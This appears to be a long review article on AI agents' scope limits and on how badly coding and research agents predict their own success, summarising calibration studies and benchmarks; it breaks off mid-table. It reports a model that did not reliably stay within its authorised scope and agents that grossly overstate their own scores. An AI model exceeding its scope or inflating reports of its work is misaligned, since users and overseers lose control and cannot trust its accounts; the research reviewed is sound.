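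OpenAI revised the Model Spec on 29 October 2026 and made faithfulness to human intent the first of five central values. The spec still holds agents to a strict scope. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes a model booking a business trip to London, which must first propose limits, here $4,000 and 24 hours, and may never exceed them. Vague wording doesn't widen the scope. In another example, a user tells the model to get a $150 flight-change fee cancelled by any means, and it finds that the airline makes exceptions only for bereaved passengers. The model may not invent a death in the family, so it has to admit that it failed and ask whether the user will pay.

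The rule on side effects did change. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that it is now a user-level principle, with clearer guidance on authorisation. Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that it used to be a root-level rule, which users can't override. He regrets the change, but also reports Claude Opus's assessment that it made no functional difference, given what users could already do. That seems right for a case like the folder, since even under the old rule a user could agree in advance that the agent might delete files. The change could matter more when a user waives the precautions in general terms without thinking about a particular loss.

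Mowshowitz describes the Model Spec as a set of principles and rules of action, and contrasts it with Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which emphasises character and virtue. A developer can check a rule such as a $4,000 limit against a log of payments. Good judgement is much harder to check, but an agent needs it when a file matters for a reason no rule covers. OpenAI also acknowledges this problem in its revision. According to Clubic, the company thinks that models that follow instructions word for word fail in unforeseen situations, while those that secretly decide what the user really wants become paternalistic.

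A model may not follow a published rule. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* includes OpenAI's admission that its current models do not yet fully reflect the new version of the guidelines. A month earlier, in September 2026, Reuters reported, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

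A high success rate would not make up for an agent exceeding its scope. If a model did so in one task out of a thousand, a product handling a million tasks a day would produce a thousand such cases. Many of the affected users would have had no chance to weigh the risk, because they had never agreed to the action. An agent's confidence that it will finish a task does not account for this risk unless "finish" includes staying within the limits.

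### The cost of asking too often

Strict limits and frequent questions can make an agent useless. If tidying the folder saves 30 minutes and each question takes 3, ten questions cancel the saving. The user also has to stay nearby to answer them. OpenAI also wants to avoid this, and in *Our approach to the Model Spec* it expects agents to fill in missing details themselves while controlling the effects of their actions in the real world.

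Too many questions can also make each one less effective. OpenAI warned in the 2025 version that asking for confirmation of trivial actions could "habituate the user to automatically confirming all requests". It gave no measurements, but Anthropic's test with a planted dangerous command, which only 13.6% of testers caught, suggests that the concern is reasonable. In the folder example, a confirmation request before a permanent deletion prevents an expected loss of 120 minutes if the user reads it, but only about 16 minutes if 13.6% of users notice a mistake. That still justifies a three-minute interruption. For a mistake that takes half an hour to repair, however, the benefit falls from 12 minutes to less than 2, which is shorter than the interruption itself.

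An agent can ask fewer questions by using what it already knows. When a user wants to compare job offers, OpenAI's revised rules let the model apply a preference the user mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours, if it makes the assumption visible and easy to correct. In another example, a user has told the model to stop them from ordering sweets on impulse. If they later ask for a chocolate fondant, the model asks them once to confirm and places the order if they do. It doesn't ask when they order cupcakes for their child's class.

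Asking early helps too, because one answer can guide many later actions. In the Upwork conversations behind *SWE-Clar*, clients who added requirements after the initial request revealed, on average, 69% of those requirements in the first quarter of the conversation. The rest came later, so an agent that asks all its questions at the start will sometimes work from outdated requirements.

Users may also pay more attention to a plan than to a single action. Claude Code users rejected plans far more often than permission requests, although plans also contain more to object to. In the folder example, the user has a much better chance of spotting a misunderstanding in one message that lists what the agent will move, what it will leave alone and where it will stop than in forty requests to move one file.

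## How well agents predict their own success

An agent can have the right tools and understand the request but still misjudge whether its work will succeed. Kaddour and colleagues, who defined P(IS), measured this judgement on 100 random coding tasks from SWE-bench Pro, which GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 each attempted. The tasks are large repairs that change an average of 107 lines across about four files.

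The estimates came from separate agents built on the same model as the agent doing the work. They could read files, search the code and look through its history, but they couldn't run or change anything. One agent made its estimate before the work began, from only the task and the code. A monitoring agent read the record of the attempt after 25%, 50% and 75% of its steps. When the patch was ready, one agent reviewed it normally and another reviewed it with instructions to look for bugs.

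| Average estimate | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| After 25% of the steps | 67% | 87% | 58% |
| After 50% | 63% | 80% | 37% |
| After 75% | 47% | 67% | 17% |
| Ordinary review of the patch | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Review that looks for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| **Actual success rate** | 35% | 22% | 27% |

(For some rows, Kaddour and colleagues report only the overconfidence. Adding the success rate gives the figures here, which rounding could shift by a point.)

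Ordinary reviewers were overconfident by 38 points for GPT, 55 for Gemini and 34 for Claude. Across all models and methods, the errors were mostly overestimates: 62% of the estimates for failed attempts were 70% or higher, while 11% of the estimates for successful attempts were below 30%.

A developer who knew only how often each model succeeds would have predicted the patches' success better than the agents did. Giving every Claude patch a 27% chance of success, the model's overall rate, produces a Brier score of about 0.20, while Claude's own estimates before and after the work scored between 0.26 and 0.36. The same method scores 0.23 for GPT, compared with 0.31 at best for its own estimates, and 0.17 for Gemini, compared with 0.51. The agents didn't have these success rates, but a developer who keeps records of past repairs would.

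Predictions were also unreliable when the models agreed. Before starting work, all three models made the same prediction (success or failure) on 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were correct.

### What the finished patch adds

The AUROC values are no better for predictions made after seeing the patch than for those made from the bug report alone, although seeing the patch should make it easier to predict whether it works. Brackets give 95% intervals where Kaddour and colleagues report them.

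| AUROC | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the work | 0.62 (0.50 to 0.75) | 0.53 | 0.64 (0.49 to 0.78) |
| Ordinary review | 0.58 (0.46 to 0.70) | 0.51 | 0.55 (0.42 to 0.67) |
| Review that looks for bugs | 0.55 (0.42 to 0.68) | 0.57 (0.43 to 0.70) | 0.64 (0.51 to 0.76) |

For all three models, the estimate made beforehand separated successes from failures slightly better than the ordinary review did, but none of the differences is statistically significant. Kaddour and colleagues find it suggestive that all three differences point the same way. This is weak evidence, because even independent results would all point the same way by chance one time in four, and these aren't independent, since the models worked on the same tasks. The data do make it unlikely that ordinary reviewers of GPT's or Claude's patches were good at spotting failures, because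 their intervals reach only 0.70 and 0.67.

Each model also made only one attempt at each task, so the experiment could not detect an ability to tell a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. Reading a patch should help most with this ability, which Hathidara measures separately.

Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a patch anchors the reviewer, who sees plausible code and stops considering what made the task hard. In one of their examples, the task was to add support for a new dark-mode setting to the component that displays pages in qutebrowser, a web browser. Before the work, the agent gave a 45% chance of success. The biggest risk it listed was getting the setting's exact name in Chromium, the underlying browser engine, wrong, because it had no external reference to check. The reviewer saw that the patch added the new value and checked the software version, judged that the logic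 seemed sound, and gave an 82% chance, but the patch failed.

The reviewer could not have determined from that patch whether the name was right, so it had little reason to become more confident. The example fits the anchoring explanation well, but it is one case among 100, and the small differences in AUROC are weak evidence of a general effect.

Another explanation for inflated confidence, from Matsnev, is that an agent has an incentive to justify an action it has already committed to. This can't fully explain the overconfidence here, because the reviewers had not written the patches. Kaddour and colleagues tested on 25 tasks whether reviewers still favoured patches by their own model. Both models were overconfident about both sets of patches, and both rated GPT's higher. GPT's average confidence was 74% in its own patches and 51% in Gemini's, while Gemini's was 91% in GPT's and 72% in its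 own. Since GPT solved more tasks, both models may have been responding to better work.

### Looking for bugs

If plausible code makes the reviewer overconfident, telling it to look for faults should help. Another failed patch, from a task on the online book catalogue OpenLibrary, added one identifier to a list of fields to fetch. The ordinary reviewer judged that this matched how the software treated other identifiers and gave the patch an 85% chance of success. The bug-finding reviewer traced the data further, found that a later function would leave the field out of the response, and gave it 25%.

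Across the 100 tasks, the bug-finding prompt lowered ECE from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT, from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude and from 0.66 to 0.53 for Gemini. It also raised the cost per patch from $0.23 to $0.52, because the reviewer took nearly twice as many steps.

A prompt can lower ECE without helping the reviewer find bugs. When most patches fail and the estimates are too high, lowering them all brings them closer to the success rate. Kaddour and colleagues therefore compared how far the estimates fell on patches that passed and on patches that failed. GPT's estimates fell by 11 or 12 points on both, and its AUROC didn't improve, so the prompt had only made it more pessimistic. Claude's estimates fell by 16 points on patches that failed and 8 on those that passed, and Gemini's by 18 and 5, which suggests that these two models found some real faults. However, neither difference is statistically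 significant (p = 0.09 for Claude and 0.18 for Gemini).

Platt scaling can produce a uniform drop in confidence like GPT's without a second review. This standard method recalibrates stated confidence by fitting an S-shaped curve to past results. Applied to GPT's ordinary reviews, it gave an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.01, compared with 0.30 for the bug-finding prompt.

That comparison is less impressive than it looks, because the paper mentions no separate tasks for testing the curve. If Kaddour and colleagues fitted and tested it on the same 100 tasks, an ECE near zero is almost guaranteed. GPT's reviews barely separated good patches from bad ones, so the fitted curve would give nearly every patch a chance of passing close to 35%, which is exactly the share that had passed. On new tasks of the same kind, the error would probably be several points, since a success rate measured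 on 100 tasks has a standard error of about 5 points.

Recalibration would still very likely beat the prompt for GPT on similar tasks. But unlike the prompt, it needs graded tasks, and it can become inaccurate when the tasks change. If a developer's bugs are easier and GPT fixes 65% of them, a recalibration curve that predicts about a 35% chance of success for every bug is underconfident by about 30 points.

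Recalibration also doesn't help a developer decide which patches to check. *Evaluator Failure Modes in Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* reports that on τ²-bench, the simulated customer-service tasks, Platt scaling left AUROC almost unchanged while greatly changing a strictly proper score. By contrast, when Kaddour and colleagues took the higher of the estimates made before and after the work, AUROC rose to 0.68 for GPT and 0.65 for Claude, the best values for either model, but overconfidence increased to 44 and 46 points.

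### Asking the agent that does the work

A developer is more likely to ask the working agent how sure it is than to start a separate reviewer. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked the model itself.

Barkan and colleagues began with BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 short Python tasks. Each model estimated its chance of solving a task in a single attempt, then tried to solve it in a separate conversation. The researchers warned the models in the prompt that predicting success and then failing would be "a very costly mistake". They also switched off the models' hidden reasoning, because a model could otherwise have solved the task there before giving its estimate.

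Despite the warning, every Llama, GPT and Claude model overestimated its success rate. Most did better than chance at predicting which tasks they would solve. More capable Claude models were steadily less overconfident and seemed to have higher AUROCs, although most of them still had lower AUROCs than several GPT and Llama models. Barkan and colleagues found no such trend among the GPT or Llama models, so more capable models were not reliably better at assessing themselves.

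These tasks take one step, so they are closer to a chat test than to repairing a login service. Besides an experiment on learning from past failures, Barkan and colleagues studied longer work using 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Five OpenAI models and five Claude models could make up to 70 tool calls per task. After each call, the model estimated its chance of eventually fixing the issue, and it gave a final estimate after submitting its work.

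All the Claude Sonnet models grew more overconfident on average as they worked, although Barkan and colleagues had expected the estimates to improve as the models became familiar with a task. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model at these tasks, became much less overconfident. The Sonnet models' AUROC rose at first because they quickly gained confidence on tasks they would go on to solve. It then fell below its starting point as their confidence slowly rose on tasks they would fail. For several of them, AUROC recovered when they were asked to reflect on the finished work. The final AUROC was significantly higher than the one after the first tool call for only four of the ten models. Models that reasoned before answering did no better than the others.

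### Rising and falling confidence

Claude Sonnet's confidence rose as it worked, while the estimates for Claude Opus 4.5 in the study by Kaddour and colleagues fell from 58% to 17%. Both shifts are errors, because new information should make calibrated estimates vary more from task to task but leave their average unchanged.

Several differences between the experiments could explain why the errors run in opposite directions. Barkan and colleagues asked the agent doing the work, which already had a plan for its next step. Kaddour and colleagues showed an unfinished attempt to a separate copy of the model that had not worked on it. An agent halfway through fixing the login service may treat a failing test as the next thing to fix, while an observer may treat it as a sign that the attempt is likely to fail.

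The prompts also encouraged different estimates. Barkan and colleagues told the agent that 70 tool calls were more than it strictly needed, and reminded it after each call how many it had used. They also said they were judging the accuracy of its estimates rather than its success at the task. Kaddour and colleagues asked the monitoring agent whether the approach was sound, whether the attempt had found the root cause, and whether there were signs of confusion. An agent answering those questions is likely to find a reason for doubt in most unfinished repairs.

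The tasks and models also differed. SWE-bench Verified is older and easier than SWE-bench Pro, and Barkan and colleagues did not test Opus 4.5. Opus 4.5 might also have lost confidence under their conditions.

The monitoring agents' estimates suggest that how the agents are asked matters more than which model is used. For GPT, Gemini and Claude, estimates fell during the work and rose again when a reviewer saw the finished patch. Claude's average rose from 17% at the last monitoring point to 61% at the review. Both averages cover the same attempts, 27% of which succeeded, so the increase must come mainly from reading a complete patch rather than an unfinished record.

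The drop in Claude's estimates was also useless as a warning of failure. They fell by an average of 46 points for attempts that succeeded and 38 for attempts that failed. A developer who stopped the attempts with the largest drops would have discarded a slightly larger share of the good repairs than of the bad ones. Gemini was a partial exception, since its AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.64 as the work went on.

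An experiment could settle the disagreement by asking the working agent and an outside copy how likely the agent is to succeed, using the same wording at the same steps of the same attempts. If the outside copy loses confidence while the working agent gains it, the difference comes from who is asked. If their confidence rises or falls together, the prompts or the tasks are more likely to be the cause.

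### How much the broken tests matter

Kaddour and colleagues' reviewers couldn't run the code, so the 73% for GPT is the confidence of a reviewer who has only read the patch. Running the project's existing tests might have exposed some of the failures. However, being able to run code doesn't seem to eliminate overconfidence. The agents in Barkan and colleagues' experiment could run any command and were still overconfident.

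The measured success rates may also be too low. Five months after the paper appeared, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's public tasks are broken. In some of them, correct repairs are graded as failures, so grading errors could explain part of the measured overconfidence. The table shows how large that part could be.

| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
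| Estimate in ordinary review | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Measured success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Success rate on the sound tasks, if every broken task failed | 50% | 31% | 39% |
| Highest possible success rate | 65% | 52% | 57% |
| Overconfidence at the highest rate | 8 points | 25 points | 4 points |

The true success rate could be at most 30 points higher than the measured one, assuming that 30 of the 100 tasks were broken, that their tests all rejected correct patches, and that the other 70 tasks were graded correctly. At that upper limit, most of the overconfidence disappears for GPT and Claude, and about half of it for Gemini.

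Claude's true success rate would be 57% only if it correctly repaired all 30 broken tasks but solved only 27 of the 70 sound ones. A more reasonable assumption is that a model does equally well on both kinds. Under that assumption, if all its measured successes came from the sound tasks, Claude's true rate would be 27 out of 70, or 39%, and its reviewer would be overconfident by 22 points. The same calculation gives overconfidence of 23 points for GPT and 46 for Gemini.

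The 30% is uncertain. A random sample of 100 public tasks could easily contain from 22 to 38 broken ones, and with 38, the most generous assumptions would remove the overconfidence for GPT and Claude. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an independent audit of the benchmark, found a smaller share of unsolvable tasks, between 15% and 24%. At 24%, the highest possible rates are 59%, 46% and 51%, which leaves the reviewers overconfident by 14, 31 and 10 points.

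Grading errors from weak tests, or from copied solutions like those The Decoder reported, would also make the measured success rates too high, so the agents would be more overconfident than the measurements show.

Measured success rates also vary by chance. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified tasks and found that a success rate based on one run per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run was used. That variation is far too small to explain a 34-point gap, but it is as large as the 4-point gap that remains for Claude under the most generous assumptions.

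Faulty grading also affects the case for the bug-finding prompt. If Claude's true success rate were 57%, the bug-finding review's average estimate of 47% would be 10 points too low, and the ordinary review would be closer. At 39%, the bug-finding review is still better. The finding that agents are overconfident is therefore fairly secure, but the size of the error and how much pessimism would correct it depend on tests that nobody has fully repaired.

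### Models from the second half of 2026

Several studies have asked models newer than GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 to judge their own work. Most still overestimate it, with at least one exception.

*AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) used ProgramBench, in which an agent gets a compiled program and its documentation and must rewrite the program from scratch. The agent's score is the percentage of hidden tests its version passes. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overestimated their scores by about 20 points on average, and their estimates were only weakly related to how well they did on each task. GPT-5.6 Sol also overestimated its scores, and on several runs it gave itself a score in the mid-90s when its program had passed fewer than half the tests.

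Claude Opus 5 underestimated its score most of the time, typically by more than 10 points. This may not reflect better self-knowledge, because Opus 5 passed 96.8% of the tests on average and so couldn't have overestimated itself by more than about 3 points on average. A harder set of programs would be a fairer test. In the one large failure that Ofengenden and Andriushchenko describe, on the source code of the PHP programming language, Opus 5 and Sol both recognised that the work had gone badly but still guessed around 70%, when their scores were 7% and 14.5%. The study is also preliminary and used different prompts for the older and newer models.

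Agents also overestimate their success when they predict it before starting work. On two sets of terminal tasks, *Blind Spots* found that GLM-5.2, the best calibrated of the models tested, overestimated its success rate by 13 and 15 points, and the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B by 38 and 41. Every model lowered its estimates for the harder set, but by less than its success rate fell.

*OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis et al., 2026) is the broadest test so far. It covers 14 models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Argon, on 26 engineering tasks such as designing an aircraft or speeding up a database. Each task has a time limit of between 4 and 18 hours. The agent can test its work on provided cases, but its final score comes from hidden ones. The tasks have no pass mark, so Cole and colleagues asked each model to read the log of each of its runs and forecast the run's score, with a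 range that should contain the score 80% of the time.

All 14 models overestimated their scores, by 21 points on average and by 40 for Argon. Their predicted ranges contained the true score in only 55% of runs. The score fell below the range in 44% of runs and almost never above it.

Part of this apparent overconfidence may come from how Cole and colleagues chose the tasks. They rejected any task on which a frontier agent already did well, which selects for tasks that are harder than they look. An agent whose forecasts were accurate across all engineering work would seem too optimistic on the tasks they kept.

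The agents underestimated how far their scores would drop from the provided cases to the hidden ones. Scores dropped by 18 points, but the agents expected a drop of only 5.5. Even when an agent knew its score on the provided cases, it overestimated its hidden score by 18.5 points. In one task, Argon wrote a program that turns engineering drawings into three-dimensional parts. The program rebuilt two example parts perfectly but scored 0.14 and 0 (out of 1) on two similar hidden parts.

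This suggests that being able to run their work is not enough for agents to judge it well. These agents ran their work for hours, and in 89% of runs they estimated their own score along the way. Half the runs included a warning that the solution might not generalise, but the forecasts for those runs were just as inflated as the rest. On two tasks, Cole and colleagues gave finished runs another hour and told the agents to check every change against the provided cases. The agents became more cautious and left their work unchanged more often, but their scores did not improve. The extra checks used the same cases as before, while the failures were in cases the agents had not thought to try.

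The agents were better at comparing attempts than at scoring them. Each model made eight attempts at every task. Cole and colleagues found that choosing the attempt with the highest forecast achieved 41% of the improvement that a perfect choice would have brought over a random one, while choosing by the score on the provided cases achieved 50%. A developer with several versions of the login repair could reasonably start with the one the agent rates highest, while expecting it to do worse in live use than the agent forecasts.

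## From confidence in each step to confidence in the whole task

An agent that misjudges a whole repair might still judge its next action well. But a developer generally can't get a reliable forecast for the task by asking how sure the agent is of each step and multiplying the answers, even if every answer is perfectly calibrated.

Suppose repairing the login service takes ten steps, all necessary, and the agent gets each step right in 95% of attempts. It states 95% confidence every time, so it is perfectly calibrated at each step. Its success rate on the whole repair depends on how the errors are spread across attempts.

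| How the errors fall | Attempts without an error |
|---|---|
| Independently of each other | 0.95¹⁰, or about 60% |
| All in the same attempts | 95% |
| Never two in the same attempt | 100% − 10 × 5% = 50% |

Errors cluster when one mistake causes others in later steps, for example when the agent misreads the error message and then edits the wrong file. The stated confidence is the same in all three rows, so the developer can't use it to tell which row applies.

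The table also treats every error as final, but agents can correct their errors. For example, a failing test may show that an edit was wrong, and the agent can then edit the line again. If the agent in the first row noticed and corrected 80% of its errors, only 1% of its steps would leave an uncorrected error, and it would complete about 90% of its repair tasks.

### Calibration at each step and for the task

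In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) define step calibration and trajectory calibration separately. An agent has step calibration if a share p of all the steps to which it gives confidence p succeed. It has trajectory calibration if, among the attempts that reach step t and to which it then gives a chance r of final success, a share r succeed. This must hold separately for every t.

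Their counterexample is an agent with two steps whose outcomes depend on one toss of a fair coin. If both steps succeed on heads, each succeeds half the time, so 50% confidence is calibrated at each step. Multiplying the two confidences gives a 25% chance of completing the task, but the true chance is 50%. If the first step instead succeeds on heads and the second on tails, the product is still 25%, but the true chance is zero.

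For two steps with success rates p₁ and p₂, the correlation ρ between their outcomes accounts for the whole difference:

P(both succeed) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁))√(p₂(1 − p₂))

With more than two steps, correlations between pairs of steps are not enough to determine the chance that the whole task succeeds. That chance is exactly the product of each step's chance of succeeding given that all the earlier ones did. In the ten-step example, when all the errors fall in the same attempts, the chance for each step is 95% at the first and 100% at the other nine. When errors never coincide, it falls from 95% at the first step to 91% at the tenth. Each step goes wrong in 5 of every 100 attempts, but only 55 attempts reach the tenth step without an error, so its 5 failures are a larger share of them.

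These calculations assume that the agent can't repair an error, and they depend on what counts as a successful step. A step can achieve its own goal and still ruin the task, as when the agent fixes one function in a way that breaks the next. Lin and colleagues point out that one could count a step as successful only if the task can still succeed after it. The product would then be right by definition, but nobody can observe such a label while the agent is working, and estimating it is the same problem as forecasting whether the task will succeed.

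One study measured how errors cluster in ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks where a built-in planner shows how far the agent is from its goal. A step counted as correct if it took the agent no further away. For the model Qwen3.5-9B, multiplying the average success rates of the first 20 steps gave a 49% chance of completing them without an error. The actual figure was 62%, which shows that the errors clustered and that multiplying made the agent look less reliable than it was.

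Multiplying an agent's stated confidence in each step usually overestimates its chance of completing the whole task, because slight overconfidence at each step compounds. If an agent states 95% confidence at each of ten independent steps but is right 90% of the time, the product of its confidences is 60%, while its true chance of getting all ten right is 35%. In a separate test on chains of four unrelated questions, Lin and colleagues found expected calibration errors of 0.16 to 0.20 for single answers and 0.36 to 0.53 for whole chains. In the one condition where errors were measurably correlated, compounded overconfidence raised the forecast by 47 points, while the correlation shifted the result by only 5.

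### Forecasts over fifty steps

A developer can ask the agent at every step how likely the whole task is to succeed, which avoids multiplying the confidences for individual steps. To score such forecasts, Lin and colleagues propose the trajectory-checkpoint expected calibration error (TC-ECE). They pair each forecast with the final outcome of its attempt and compute an ordinary ECE over all the pairs. This requires grading only the final result of each attempt, not each step.

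They warn that pooling all the steps can hide errors. Suppose an agent always forecasts a 60% chance of success. Of 100 attempts, 50 succeed before step 10, and 20 of the 50 still running at step 10 succeed later. At step 1 the forecast is 10 points too low, since 70 attempts succeed. At step 10 it is 20 points too high, since only 20 of the remaining 50 do. But pooling the two steps gives 150 forecasts, 90 of which belong to successful attempts. That is 60%, matching the forecast, so the TC-ECE is zero.

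Lin and colleagues tested four models. Two answered 300 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from several articles, with a limit of six steps. The other two worked on ALFWorld with a limit of 50 steps. The gaps below are the mean forecast minus the success rate, in percentage points.

| Model and tasks | Success rate | TC-ECE | Early gap | Late gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, HotpotQA | 66% | 0.125 | −10 | +29 |
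| Gemini 3.1 Pro, HotpotQA | 72% | 0.248 | +25 | +61 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, ALFWorld | 51% | 0.209 | −12 | +42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ALFWorld | 32% | 0.650 | +30 | +83 |

All four models were far too confident late in their attempts, although Gemini's late figure rests on only 13 forecasts. Two of them were too cautious at first, so their pooled scores average errors in opposite directions. Recalibrating the pooled forecasts of Qwen2.5-32B cut its TC-ECE to 0.028 but left its late overconfidence almost unchanged.

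The researchers then compared the forecasts with a baseline that used only the step number. They fitted it to graded attempts, which gave it information the models lacked. On ALFWorld the baseline did much better, with an AUROC of 0.755 against 0.533 for Qwen3.5-9B's forecasts and 0.768 against 0.293 for Llama's. The step number is informative there because failing attempts tend to run to the step limit. The easiest type of task took 16 steps on average and succeeded 97% of the time, while the hardest took 46 and succeeded 14% of the time. On HotpotQA, Gemini's forecasts separated successes from failures better than the baseline did but were much worse calibrated, and the differences for Qwen2.5-32B were too small to be conclusive. This baseline is similar to the count of tool calls that performed so well in Bouchard and Chauhan's tests.

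The baseline's higher AUROC on ALFWorld is weaker evidence against the models than it seems, because these AUROCs compare forecasts from different steps. The baseline gets credit for rating an attempt at step 5 above another at step 45, but it gives all attempts at the same step the same number, so its AUROC among them would be 0.5. Comparing across steps also helps explain Llama's AUROC of 0.293. Llama's forecasts rose from about 60% in the first ten steps to over 80% in the last ten, when most of the attempts still running were failing. The score therefore doesn't show that, at any given step, the attempts Llama was more confident about were more likely to fail.

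In the ALFWorld data, repairing an error usually didn't save the attempt. Both models stated more than 84% confidence, on average, in their first wrong action. In about six out of ten attempts with an error, the agent later got back to where it had been before the error. Yet only 10% of Qwen's attempts with an error succeeded, and 8% of Llama's. Lin and colleagues conclude that undoing the errors used up the remaining steps. Hard tasks may also cause both early errors and failure. Rerunning the same tasks with a limit of 100 steps would show how much of the effect comes from lost steps.

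### What a model can learn by examining itself

Much of what decides an attempt comes from outside the model. Oh, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents*, write the uncertainty U of a whole attempt as a sum:

U(attempt) = U(request) + Σ [U(action | history) + U(observation | action, state)]

The sum runs over the turns of the attempt. An observation is whatever comes back after an action, such as a search result or a customer's reply. U is usually entropy, which is zero when only one outcome is possible and grows as probability is spread more evenly over the possible outcomes. Because each term is conditioned on what came before, the sum holds even when the steps depend on each other.

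The model can estimate only the action terms from its own word probabilities, because the actions are the only part it produces. A user writes the request, and users and tools supply the observations. The agent may be certain that it will query the login database and have no idea whether the database will respond. Oh and colleagues tested whether an agent's model could estimate the probabilities of a customer's messages on τ²-bench, where a separately prompted language model plays the customer. The agent's model assigned the messages markedly different probabilities from the model that wrote them. An agent can still give a number for how unclear a request seems, as in Matsnev's experiment, but that number is a judgement about the user.

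The action terms don't measure the chance of failure either. If the agent could equally well begin with either of two files, its entropy is high although both choices lead to a correct repair. Its entropy can also be low when it is certain of a wrong action. On the retail and telecom tasks of τ²-bench, Oh and colleagues averaged the entropy of all the words that GPT-4.1 and Kimi-K2.5 wrote in each attempt. This average predicted failure with an AUROC between 0.468 and 0.664. Stated confidence predicted success slightly better, with an AUROC between 0.523 and 0.685.

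Averaging also doesn't account for an action's purpose. A question to the customer can resolve doubts that would otherwise affect every later turn, so a good method should lower its uncertainty estimate after a useful answer. A plain average can't take the answer's usefulness into account, and on the telecom tasks it fell more sharply towards the end of failed attempts than of successful ones. Researchers also have little data to build a better method, since only 4 of the 44 agent benchmarks that Oh and colleagues surveyed grade every turn.

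### When confidence starts to predict the outcome

A forecast can save time or prevent damage only if it separates good attempts from bad ones before they end. *Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on research tasks, where an agent searches the web and reads pages to answer a difficult question. The study ran five open-weight models on BrowseComp, its Chinese counterpart and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. Each agent could make up to 80 tool calls and stated its confidence at every step.

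At the end of an attempt, stated confidence had a mean AUROC of 0.85. Halfway through, stated confidence and the four measures based on word probabilities all scored 0.60 or lower, and 90% of the way through they were all still below 0.70. Combining the five in a trained classifier didn't help. The agents were also overconfident. Their mean confidence at the halfway point was 77%, but only 31% of the attempts succeeded.

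Li and colleagues attribute the weak early signal to agents changing direction. In one attempt, the agent had to identify a headmaster who taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. It searched for headmasters who had become ambassadors, then for ones who had taught a laureate, then for ones who had done both, while its confidence fell from 70% to 55%. The combined search led to the right man, and the agent's confidence rose to 95%. Its earlier confidence figures were about searches it later abandoned. On BrowseComp, 87% of attempts included at least one such switch, and the average was 8.5. The correlation between confidence and success stayed below 0.15 before the last switch and had reached 0.3 to 0.5 five steps after it.

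An AUROC of 0.85 is much higher than the AUROCs for finished software repairs in the previous section. One likely reason is that an agent can check a candidate answer, such as the headmaster, against every clue in the question, whereas a patch can look right and still fail a test the agent has never seen.

Early confidence was more useful on TerminalBench 2.0, a set of 89 tasks in which the agent types commands into a computer terminal.

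| AUROC of stated confidence | Halfway | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Research tasks, mean of five models | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| Terminal tasks, GLM-4.7 | 0.717 | 0.789 |
| Terminal tasks, Qwen3.5-122B | 0.781 | 0.866 |
| Terminal tasks, Qwen3.5-27B | 0.655 | 0.851 |

Li and colleagues suggest that this is because actions persist. A web search changes nothing, so the agent can abandon it and start again. A command may alter files that every later command depends on, which makes it harder to change direction, and agents did change direction less often on the terminal tasks. The explanation is reasonable, but the two kinds of task differ in other ways. If the terminal tasks vary more in difficulty, an agent could score well early on just by recognising the easy ones. The advantage also doesn't extend to all coding, since confidence during the work was a poor guide in the experiments by Kaddour and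 colleagues and by Barkan and colleagues. Giving an agent the same terminal tasks with a command that restores the original files would test the idea more directly.

The word "halfway" also makes these forecasts sound more useful than they are, because nobody knows where the halfway point is until the attempt has ended. An agent at step 20 might be about to finish or might have 60 steps to go.

Ma, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *From Sequence to Structure*, are more hopeful about early warnings. Their method links each step to the earlier ones it depends on, such as an action it repeats or an error message it responds to, and passes uncertainty along those links. They report that it detects failures in unfinished attempts sooner than other methods. In the failed attempts they studied, the riskiest steps were spread over the whole run. The improvement is modest, though. For MiniMax-M2.7, the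 average AUROC over three benchmarks was 0.718, compared with 0.694 for the best existing method. The three benchmarks did not include BrowseComp, where agents change direction so often.

### Learning from the record of a whole attempt

*Agentic Confidence Calibration* (Zhang, Xiong and Wu, 2026) introduces Holistic Trajectory Calibration, a method that learns from graded attempts which patterns are associated with success, instead of using the agent's stated confidence. It takes the probability the model assigned to each word it wrote, at every step, and condenses these probabilities into 48 features of four kinds: how confidence changes from step to step, how much it fluctuates within a step, what it was at the first and last steps, and how long the attempt and its steps were.

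A logistic regression then turns the features into a chance of success, σ(w·x + b). Here x is the list of features, w holds a weight for each, b is a constant, and σ is an S-shaped curve that converts any number into a probability. One version keeps all 48 features, and a reduced version drops those that add little. Zhang and colleagues chose a simple model because graded attempts are expensive. When trained on 100 to 400 attempts, neural networks that took the raw probabilities as input had larger and more erratic errors.

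They tested the method on eight benchmarks: SimpleQA, HotpotQA, StrategyQA, MATH500, GPQA, MMLU-Pro, Humanity's Last Exam and GAIA. They report that it had better calibration and discrimination overall than existing methods. The table compares the reduced version with the average word probability in the agent's last step.

| Benchmark | ECE, last step | ECE, whole run | AUROC, last step | AUROC, whole run |
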